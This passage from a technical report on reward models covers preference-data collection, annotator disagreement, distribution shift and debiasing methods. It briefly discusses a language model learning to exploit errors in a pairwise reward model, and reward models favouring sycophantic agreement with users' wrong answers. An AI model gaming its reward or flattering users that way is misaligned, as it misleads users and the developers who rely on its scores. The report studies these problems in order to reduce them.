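| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Training on the two datasets with the lowest connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, even though their margins were larger than SHP's. Four datasets are not much evidence, though, and their labels came from different judges applying different criteria. PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels could have lowered accuracy on general requests regardless of the dataset's connectivity.

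The size of the connectivity scores is also odd. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test pairs. One likely reason is that the calculation finds the worst-covered direction among thousands, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. Until someone explains this better, connectivity is more useful for ranking candidate datasets than for deciding whether one is good enough.

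### Telling these causes apart from true disagreement

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. In preference data, the inputs are the prompts and responses, and the labels are people's choices. The method compares choices only on response pairs that could plausibly have come from either dataset.

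To find them, the developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of old and new pairs to tell which dataset a pair came from. If it gives a pair a probability q of being new, the pair gets weight q if it is actually old and 1 − q if it is actually new. Pairs that the classifier recognises easily therefore count for little. Suppose the results are:

| Test pairs | Labels from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
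| All old pairs | Old pool | 72% |
| Old pairs, weighted toward common ones | Old pool | 70% |
| New pairs, weighted toward common ones | New population | 66% |
| All new pairs | New population | 60% |

Of the 12-point drop, the 4 points between the middle rows come from a change in how people choose, and the other 8 come from changes in the prompts and responses. An average can hide larger changes in part of the data, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to subgroups. Users first set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum change worth reporting.

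The method fails when the datasets have little in common. A classifier could easily separate PRISM's 50-word replies from HelpSteer3's much longer ones, leaving few pairs to compare. The developer then has to create shared pairs, which takes three experiments.

The first is to swap prompts, so that each pool judges the other pool's prompts as well as its own. The same language models write all the responses. This gives four accuracies for the reward model. The three columns of results below are hypothetical.

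| Who judges which prompts | If the prompts are to blame | If the judges are to blame | If only the combination fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pool, old prompts | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| New population, old prompts | 70% | 62% | 71% |
| Old pool, new prompts | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| New population, new prompts | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last column shows what confounding could look like. The model works on the new people and the new prompts when each is taken separately, but not on the new people's choices on their own prompts.

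The second experiment tests the effect of style. The developer rewrites a response, changing only its length, formatting or tone, and asks both pools to compare the two versions. If both pools are indifferent but the reward model scores the longer version much higher, the model has learned a shortcut. If one pool prefers the longer version and the other the shorter, the pools have different tastes, and correcting the model for length would remove a real preference.

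The third is to have both pools judge a shared set of pairs under the same instructions, with several judges from each pool per pair. Some disagreement between pools is normal, because people within a pool disagree too. If a share p of the old pool and a share q of the new population choose the first response, then

average agreement within the pools − agreement between the pools = (p − q)².

In the earlier example, 70% of the annotator pool and 40% of the target population chose the detailed answer. Two people agree 58% of the time if both are from the pool, 52% if both are from the target population, and 46% if one is from each. The average agreement within groups is therefore 55%, which is 9 points higher than the agreement across groups. This difference is the square of the gap between the groups' choices (0.3² = 0.09). If the average difference over many response pairs is near zero,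 the two groups make nearly the same choices on this set, even if people within each group often disagree.

If 100 people from each pool each judge 20 of the 200 shared pairs, every pair gets ten judges per pool. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the pool labels among people, as in a group audit. Recording how strong each preference is also helps. When *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked for real disagreement in datasets with three to five judges per pair, it excluded pairs on which every judge reported a tie or only a slight preference.

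If the pools do differ, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) offers a way to investigate what they differ about. The method searches for the smallest set of features whose effects have to change for the old model to recover its accuracy on new data. If changing the effect of refusals alone recovers most of the lost accuracy, the two pools probably disagree mainly about refusals.

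| Result | Likely cause | What to collect next |
|---|---|---|
| The pools agree on shared pairs, but accuracy is low on new prompts even for the old pool | Training comparisons don't cover the new ones | The old pool's choices on the new prompts and responses |
| The pools agree, but the model gives very different scores to versions that differ only in style | A shortcut | Pairs in which the favoured style belongs to the worse response |
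| The pools agree, but accuracy is low where two good qualities conflict | Correlated qualities | More conflicting pairs, from either pool |
| Accuracy is low only for certain combinations of people and prompts | Confounding with too little overlap | Each group's choices on the other's prompts |
| The pools differ on shared pairs by more than chance | True disagreement | Labels from the new population, with a record of who gave them |

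## Collecting preference data that carries over to other people

A developer collecting new labels has to decide whom to recruit, who writes the prompts, which responses to show, how many people judge each pair and what to record about the annotators. Each decision affects whether the reward model will work for people outside the annotator pool.

### Whom to recruit

The number of people needed depends on how much the target population disagrees. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), only nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated responses to 3,490 questions about culture, including etiquette, proverbs and everyday habits. They scored each response from 1 to 10 for how well it met native speakers' expectations. Nine other native speakers re-rated a sample and largely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

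The ratings were useful for training. Gemma2-9B, a small language model, scored 5.09 out of 10 on the Japanese test questions before tuning. It scored 5.06 after tuning on 12,900 general-purpose preference pairs, and 5.28 after tuning on CARE's 757 Japanese training questions. GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing answers with human references. But Llama 3.1 8B did as well in Arabic with general data as with CARE's, and Mistral-7B barely improved in Japanese, probably because it had too little knowledge of Japan before tuning.

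CARE mostly covers shared knowledge and customs, which may explain the high agreement. Two people can describe a custom, but representing a country's range of tastes and values takes more people. To capture that range, Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited 3,603 people for the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026): 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. Participants made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, and earned $28 to $90 an hour.

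The sample still missed its targets. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which may have kept out people with less education. In the US, 42% of annotators had at least started a graduate degree. After a second recruitment wave, the researchers could select 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not education.

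Adding missing groups in a later wave makes it hard to tell whether differences in their choices come from the group or the wave. It is better to fill every quota throughout the collection period, translate the instructions, and test the software with older people beforehand. Reweighting can correct a modest imbalance later, but it can't supply the choices of people who never took part.

### Who writes the prompts

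When annotators write their own prompts, different groups may judge pairs on mostly different topics. Suppose 100 doctors and 100 lay people each judge 20 pairs, and 90% of the doctors' prompts are technical while 90% of the lay people's are everyday questions. The doctors then judge 1,800 technical pairs and 200 everyday ones, and the lay people judge the reverse. If the developer instead assigns prompts at random from a bank split equally between the two kinds, each group judges about 1,000 pairs of each kind.

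Random assignment restores overlap even if nobody recorded who is a doctor, because a random draw doesn't depend on any trait of the person. The developer still needs to know who the doctors are to learn how their preferences differ.

A drawback of assigned prompts is that people no longer judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks for a diet plan knows what they want from it, while a stranger has to guess and may judge by style or length instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their survey, which assigned prompts at random. A prompt bank also reflects the choices of the people who made it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote Community Alignment's fixed prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health and hate speech, so those prompts probably miss many of the topics on which people differ most.

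Community Alignment therefore uses both kinds of prompt. Annotators judged fixed prompts first and then wrote their own, so practice or fatigue could explain a difference between the two. Alternating them would avoid this. A developer could also give each person's prompts to randomly chosen others, then check how well the others' choices predict the prompt writer's.

Guo and colleagues held the number of training pairs constant and got the best results on a local culture when they used an equal mix of questions about local and foreign cultures.

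### Which responses people see

No number of annotators can reveal a preference about something that all the responses have in common. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and a person's score for a reply is

score = 0.85 × practical advice + b × religious comfort,

where each feature is either 0 or 1. Anna likes religious comfort (b = 2) and Ben dislikes it (b = −2). If both replies are secular and only one gives practical advice, the score gap is 0.85 for both people, so each chooses the practical reply 70% of the time. The value of b makes no difference, and it would make none if both replies were religious. A million annotators would pin down the 70% very precisely without showing anything about religion. But if one reply offers religious comfort and the other doesn't, and neither gives advice, Anna chooses the religious one 88% of the time and Ben 12%.

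To find out whether real responses have this problem, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, the replies differed along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, diversity). Participants chose among a reply from each end of the dimension, a balanced reply and Llama 3.3 70B's default reply. Each person's choices were averaged to give a position between 0 and 1 on each dimension.

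People's positions varied widely within every country, and in similar ways across countries. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed the answers on the same scales. Nearly all the models' English answers were secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's positions were at or above the lowest model's on both dimensions.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default reply, which Americans did 61% of the time, so an American's position on one dimension is based on only about three choices. Someone who picked at random would often end up near 0.25 or 0.75, so much of the variation could be chance.

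The evidence about the responses is stronger. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional reply 15% of the time on average, and a survival reply 30% of the time. So at most 15% of such sets could show whether someone prefers a traditional reply to the alternatives.

To solve this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the shares to 60% for traditional replies and 53% for survival replies, though the researchers didn't name either value in the request.

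They then tested whether language models could learn more from such sets. They made three datasets with the same PRISM prompts but different responses. GPT-4o labelled the responses according to one value at a time, for example by choosing the most traditional. After training, GPT-4o judged how often the tuned model expressed that value more than the original model did, where 50% means no change. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training on the chosen responses, followed by DPO.

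| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | PRISM's original responses from 21 models | One model, negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Negatively correlated responses gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons across four methods and two model sizes. Since the same judge applied the same criteria each time, the responses must have limited what the models could learn. But the judge was GPT-4o rather than a person, the trained models were language models rather than reward models, and the experiment covered only two dimensions of values. It is still unknown whether using such responses helps a reward model predict real people's choices.

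Deliberately varied responses can also cause a response shift, because a deployed model's responses will usually differ less from each other. Community Alignment shows three varied responses and one default response in the first turn of each conversation. A developer should likewise include ordinary responses from the language model it plans to tune.

### How many people judge each pair

With one judge per pair, a fixed budget covers the most prompts, but you can't tell whether people are almost evenly split or almost unanimous. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten judges each. Even ten judges give only a rough estimate of how many people in a population prefer a response. If 70% do, the share among ten judges will typically be between 55% and 85%.

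Research on evaluation data gives conflicting advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) recommends more judges per item. In two of its three datasets, tests that compared the full spread of people's answers worked best with 40 to 100 judges per item.

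The right number of judges per pair depends on the purpose. Estimating an average over many prompts requires more prompts, while measuring disagreement about a particular prompt requires more judges. A training set can therefore have one judge for most pairs, plus a smaller shared set with ten or more judges per pair for estimating the noise ceiling and comparing groups.

### More people or more labels from each person

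Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. With m people giving n labels each, and m large, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m),

where W is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels and B is the variance of the average loss between people. More labels per person reduce only W/n, so with a fixed number of people some error remains however many labels each one gives. For a fixed total number of labels, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a different person.

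In practice, each new person also costs money to recruit and train. If that costs F per person and each label costs c, the limit is lowest for a given budget when

n = √((F/c) · (W/B)).

Suppose recruitment and training cost $15 per person, each comparison costs $1, and the intra-annotator correlation is 0.05, as in the earlier examples. Then W/B is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the best n is about 17. A budget of $20,000 would buy the following.

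| Labels per person | People | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,167 |
| 17 | 625 | 10,625 | 5,903 |
| 30 | 444 | 13,320 | 5,437 |
| 100 | 173 | 17,300 | 2,908 |

Collecting 30 labels per person instead of 17 reduces the equivalent number of independent labels by only 8% and gives more data on each person. A single label per person is not enough to learn individual tastes or test a personalised model. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that one such model reached 59.8% accuracy with one preference pair per user, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Testing the model requires additional labels from each person.

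### What to record about each annotator

The most important thing to record is a stable identifier for each annotator, a random code that stays the same across sessions and doesn't reveal their name. Without one, a developer can't hold out all of an annotator's labels or calculate an accurate margin of error. Pandita and colleagues showed how much this matters using a dataset in which the same raters judged batches of 20 social media comments. In their simulation, 500 labels seemed enough to tell two models apart by accuracy, but the number rose to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the batches.

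With annotator identifiers, researchers can also correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. For each PRISM participant, Raj fitted a line from the reward model's scores to that person's ratings, and pulled it toward the average line when the person's data were weak. The typical error in predicting new ratings fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3% because shifting or stretching someone's scale doesn't change which response they rate higher.

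Demographic information was no substitute, because only one of six attributes, gender, was detectably linked to how people used the scale, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their baseline ratings. An audit by group still requires demographic data, but broad categories are safer because detailed profiles can identify people.

Each record should also include the time, the version of the instructions, who wrote the prompt, which model wrote each response, and the order in which the responses appeared on screen. For some pairs, it is worth paying annotators to explain their choices in writing, because their reasons can show whether two annotators mean the same thing by "helpful". Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons.

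### Whether the labels reflect stable preferences

The same person sometimes gives very different ratings to identical or similar text. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

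The researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of exact repeats in PRISM. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases, because the content gave little basis for one. They thought the person had formed a preference on the spot in another 32%, depending on what came to mind. A preference formed this way still carries some information, but it may not hold in another context. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content, as nobody asked the participants for their reasons.

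Ratings may exaggerate the problem for reward models. Someone in a generous mood might rate every reply 30 points higher without changing which one they prefer. PRISM's preference pairs are built from ratings on the same screen, so a shift like that cancels out. A better check is to repeat whole pairs in a later session with the responses in the opposite order. A "no preference" option also lets people avoid inventing an opinion.

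Working conditions might also affect annotators' preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could make annotators favour responses that immediately validate people's feelings. If 20% of labels came from annotators in this state, and they were 15 percentage points more likely than otherwise to choose such responses, the overall rate of choosing them would rise by 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

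Shared conditions could also make annotators' choices more alike. In one illustration, 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators.

This is a proposal for an audit, and it lacks direct evidence that the effect occurs in preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. But a developer can easily test the idea by recording session times and recent exposure to distressing prompts, and by showing the same pairs early in some annotators' sessions and late in others'.

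### Removing unreliable annotators without removing a minority

Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms makes the remaining pool stricter, because the less consistent half rated content 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Demographic and ideological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the pool could look just as diverse after filtering despite losing many of its more permissive annotators.

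Suppose 30 of 100 annotators are permissive, and a filter removes 12 of them and 7 of the other 70. The permissive share falls from 30% to 22%, which could reverse the majority on a closely divided prompt.

Some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost everything 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

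Removing people for failing checks with an obvious right answer is safer. Community Alignment's attention tests offered one relevant response among absurd ones, such as a recipe in reply to a request for a science essay, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more during training. It also removed people for poor written explanations, which had to be in English, so this rule may have penalised weak English. In total, the team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

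Before deleting anyone's labels, a developer should take the pairs that both groups labeled and compare the choices of the people who would be removed with those of the people who would be kept. If the choices differ systematically, it is worth training one reward model with the labels and one without them, and reporting both results.

### A plan for $20,000

Suppose a developer has $20,000 to adapt an existing reward model to users in Mexico and, as above, pays $15 per person and $1 per comparison. Labels can cost less than this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used fewer than 20 annotators, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 from a commercial service. A broad sample is likely to cost more. At Community Alignment's hourly rates, a two-minute comparison costs between $0.93 and $3.00.

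The developer first spends $1,800 on a pilot in which 40 people make 30 comparisons each, and sets aside $200 to generate responses. The remaining $18,000 pays for 400 people to make 30 comparisons each, divided as follows.

| Comparisons per person | What they judge | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Randomly assigned prompts | 4,800 | Overlap between groups and topics |
| 10 | Their own prompts | 4,000 | Realistic questions, judged by the person who asked |
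| 5 | Pairs from a shared set of 100, with 20 judges each | 2,000 | Noise ceiling and differences between groups |
| 3 | Repeats from an earlier session, with the responses in the opposite order | 1,200 | Consistency |

Two recruitment firms each supply half of the annotators in every quota, so that one firm's working conditions don't affect everyone. They fill the quotas for age, education and region at the same rate throughout, and the instructions are in Spanish. Half of the response pairs come from negatively correlated sampling, and the other half are ordinary responses from the language model that the developer plans to tune.

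Of the 400 people, 240 supply training data, 60 help choose settings and 100 are reserved for the final test. The shared pairs stay out of training, and the test group's assigned prompts come from a separate part of the bank. That leaves 5,280 comparisons for training, not counting repeats, and 2,200 for testing. At 65% accuracy and a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on the test is about 2.9 points.

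The pilot can change this plan. If the correlation is about 0.2, the best number of comparisons per person falls from 17 to 8, so the developer should recruit more people. If people repeat only 60% of their choices, the developer should rewrite the instructions and run another small pilot before paying for the other 12,000 comparisons.

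## Training one reward model to hold up across datasets

The plan for Mexico works because the developer knows who the new users are and can pay some of them to judge responses. A developer who publishes a reward model for anyone to download doesn't know who will use it or what text it will score. That developer can still choose how the model computes its score, how far training may change the underlying language model, which shortcuts to correct, and what data to use.

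These choices can make the reward model rely less on the wording and style of one dataset, but none of them can supply the preferences of a group missing from the data.

### Explicit and implicit scores

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested whether the implicit score from DPO could replace a separately trained scalar model. They trained both kinds from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one chat dataset at a time, and tested each on that dataset and five others. The scalar model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons on new pairs from the training dataset, but in over 90% on the other datasets. The implicit score's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

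The difference also affected language models tuned with these scores. In iterative DPO, a reward model ranks newly generated responses and the language model trains on the ranking. After ordinary DPO, a small Gemma model beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of AlpacaEval prompts, adjusted for length. Two more rounds of training raised this to 13.9% with the scalar model's rankings and 11.1% with the implicit model's.

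Razin and colleagues explained the gap by following a single training step. To keep the algebra manageable, they held the language model's internal representations fixed and trained only the last layer. After a step on a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, a scalar model's score for another response z changes by

η · g · ⟨φ(z), φ(w) − φ(l)⟩.

As before, φ is the language model's list of numbers for a response. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The learning rate is η, and g is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. The words of z don't appear in the formula. If z paraphrases w, the language model will usually represent the two in similar ways, so z's score rises along with w's.

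An implicit score rises only if the model gives the response's exact words a higher probability. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely at some point in a response makes "Certainly" less likely there. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

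The effect is smaller on real preference data, and it doesn't always favour the scalar model. These accuracies are averages over six language models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
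| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

No one has yet explained why the implicit models lead by ten points in the third row. A developer who trains on chat and expects questions about mathematics or code should test both kinds of model.

An older explanation for the gap was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although they could not produce any correct routes.

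### Scoring two responses together

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first response. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model should depend less on which responses its developers sampled. In the earlier three-colour example, comparisons with green put red above blue in any ranking by fitted scores, although three of the five people preferred blue. With enough data, a pairwise model would learn that people choose blue over red 60% of the time, whether or not anyone had compared either colour with green.

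This result assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Munos and colleagues accept that, with limited data, a pairwise model's accuracy still depends on how many similar pairs it saw in training. Their argument also covers only changes in prompts and responses. The 60% describes only those five people, so a pairwise model is no better protected than a scalar one against a population with different tastes.

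In October 2026, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argued that the extra flexibility can make pairwise models easier to exploit. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n labels for every pair, and assume that a single set of scores fits people's choices. A pairwise method that learns each pair separately has only n labels for it. A scalar method estimates each response's score from all K − 1 comparisons that include it. With probability 1 − δ, the largest error in any predicted preference is at most

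√(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n) for the pairwise method, and

√(2(K − 1) · ln(2K/δ) / nK²) for the scalar one.

For 16 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 9 percentage points. The pairwise model may therefore make larger mistakes that a language model could learn to exploit when that model is its evaluator.

Formenti and colleagues call this argument heuristic. A real pairwise model applies what it learns from one pair to others, which should narrow the gap. The example also assumes away the problem that Munos and colleagues want to solve. No single set of scores fits the colours, so the scalar model has an error there that more labels would not remove.

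Both arguments are theoretical, so it is reasonable to choose based on compute. Best-of-16 sampling takes 16 runs of a scalar model, while comparing every pair takes 120 runs of a pairwise model. A scalar model is the better default unless the mix of responses will change a lot and checks show that single scores fit people's real choices badly.

### Staying close to the starting model

A language model learns a great deal from other text before it is trained on preferences. Training on one preference dataset can replace some of that knowledge with features that are useful only on that dataset. Representation anchoring (ANCHOR), a method from Le and colleagues, is meant to limit this loss.

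The developer first makes a frozen copy of the starting model. During training, both the copy and the model being trained read each response. At every token of the response, the final layer of each model produces a list of numbers, and the method compares the two lists:

distance = average of (trained model's number − frozen copy's number)²,

taken over all the response's tokens and all entries in the lists. The loss for a pair of responses a and b is then

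loss = preference loss + λ · (distance for a + distance for b).

If the numbers typically move by 10, each distance is 100. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.02, compared with a preference loss of 0.36 in the first example of this kind. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ and got better results with each reduction, down to 0.0001. An even weaker penalty might work better.

Running the frozen copy adds about 14% to training time. The developer discards it afterwards, so scoring costs nothing extra.

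Le and colleagues compared anchoring with simpler ways to limit how much the model changes:

- Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset stops improving.
- A smaller adapter gives the model less room to change. The standard set-up trained add-on matrices of rank 16, and this version used rank 8.
- Weight interpolation mixes the trained model's weights with the starting model's.
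- L2-SP adds a penalty for the squared distance between the trained weights and the starting weights.

In this comparison, a Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 pairs labelled by a smaller teacher model. The table shows the student's gain over its teacher on each test set, in percentage points.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
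| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller adapter | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring, final layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| Anchoring, middle layers | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |

Every alternative beat plain training on both new datasets, so part of anchoring's benefit comes from changing the model less. L2-SP did best on UltraFeedback but was four points behind anchoring on Anthropic's pairs. Early stopping needs no extra code or computation, so it makes sense to try it first.

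The gain of 8.19 points on Anthropic's pairs brought the student to only 61.2% accuracy, about level with the same language model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels and well short of the 72.6% from training on Anthropic's own data. In this case, anchoring made up for the teacher's bad labels but did not reduce the loss from changing datasets.

This was also one of anchoring's best results. Across all 24 moves between datasets, anchoring beat plain training 18 times, tied once and lost five times. On average, it scored about 1.6 points higher for helpfulness and 0.4 higher for harmlessness. The clearest failure was a Qwen model that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data. With anchoring it scored 2.6 points below its teacher, while plain training roughly matched the teacher. Changing λ or the anchored layer didn't fix this. Anchoring might help less with an ordinary reward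 model trained on people's choices, since that model would have no teacher whose mistakes it could copy.

GRM, a method from 2024, protects the representations differently, by keeping the layer that predicts the next word alongside the one that outputs the score and training both. The representations they share therefore have to remain useful for writing text. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists a RewardBench score of 87.0 for GRM and 84.7 for an ordinary scalar model, both based on Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with subtle errors and changes of style, three versions of GRM scored between 67.3 and 68.2. A Skywork reward model trained on other data and without this regularisation scored 70.1, so the choice of training data may matter more than the regularisation.

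WARM, also from 2024, trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their weights into one model. Training takes several times as much compute, but scoring does not. Averaging is meant to cancel out quirks of individual runs while keeping features common to all of them. The weight interpolation in the table above is related, but it mixes a single reward model with its starting point, so its modest gains are little evidence of how well WARM works. Averaging also can't remove a shortcut that every run has learned from the same data.

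### Correcting known shortcuts

A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can sometimes remove it from a finished model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for length, using answers to school mathematics problems. They took concise correct answers and had a language model write longer versions. They averaged the reward model's final-layer numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents verbosity.

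To correct a response with final-layer numbers h, the method removes the part of h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − ⟨p, h⟩ · p.

A scalar model's score is a weighted sum of h with weights w, so the corrected score equals

old score − ⟨w, p⟩ · ⟨p, h⟩.

If the model's weight on verbosity, ⟨w, p⟩, is 0.5, and one response is 2 units more verbose than another, the correction lowers its score relative to the other by 1. If the weight is negative, because the model penalises long answers, the same formula restores some of the points the longer response lost. Negative weights occur in several newer reward models, which have the opposite of the traditional bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the models ended up preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones.

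The correction worked on length bias, a preference for certain positions in a list of options, and a bias against expressing uncertainty. Before correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards, all five penalised uncertainty less.

The effect on overall performance was small. With the length correction, the share of mathematics problems on which the reward models picked a correct answer out of 64 rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues treated any fall below 5 points as acceptable, which is generous because about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. For open-ended prompts, they built a new direction p from that kind of text, so a correction may need rebuilding when the kind of text changes.

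This method did not correct two other biases. The reward models sided with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The reward models also favoured or penalised the styles of particular language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them. This style bias was the shortcut that best predicted memorisation in the PRISM dataset.

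Ye and colleagues try to prevent shortcuts during training. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset.) They measure length and vocabulary directly and have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(score gap − λ₁ · similarity) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations).

The similarity is close to 1 when two responses nearly match in features such as length and tone, and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting it makes the model learn more from pairs that it cannot rank by a shortcut. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and a measured feature within a training batch.

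Starting from Llama 3 8B, this method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for the ordinary scalar model. On RM-Bench, its scores no longer correlated much with length, tone or sycophancy. But it was right on 90.6% of the easy pairs and only 46.9% of the hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The result on hard pairs is below chance and below the 53.0% that one of the other models scored. The new model therefore seems to rely on style in a way the correlations don't show. Its reported RM-Bench average of 71.0 is also uncertain, because its scores by subject average 73.1 and its scores by difficulty average 71.3, and these two averages should be equal.

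The method also depends on which features the developer treats as shortcuts. Ye and colleagues' list includes helpfulness and creativity, as rated by GPT-4o, though many people want both in a response.

Written reasons could also make a reward model rely less on style, but the evidence from transfer between datasets is discouraging. In Le and colleagues' tests on new datasets, SEAM, which uses a strong model's written reasons, averaged 8.1 points below models trained on those datasets' own labels, while plain training averaged 6.4 points below. SEAM may have done worse because a small model made the final choices, so reasons written by people might still help.

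### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model's biases can partly cancel out, so removing one may make the model worse. For example, a model might add 0.6 for a long response, 0.5 for a confident one and 0.3 for a correct one. A long, hesitant, correct response then scores 0.9, and a short, confident, wrong one scores 0.5. Without the bonus for length, the correct response scores only 0.3 and ranks below the wrong one.

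In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with scores from a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. The penalties shortened responses, but the language model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

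Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Some of it may simply be because a short answer has less room for caveats or for working through a problem. Either way, a developer who checked only response length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

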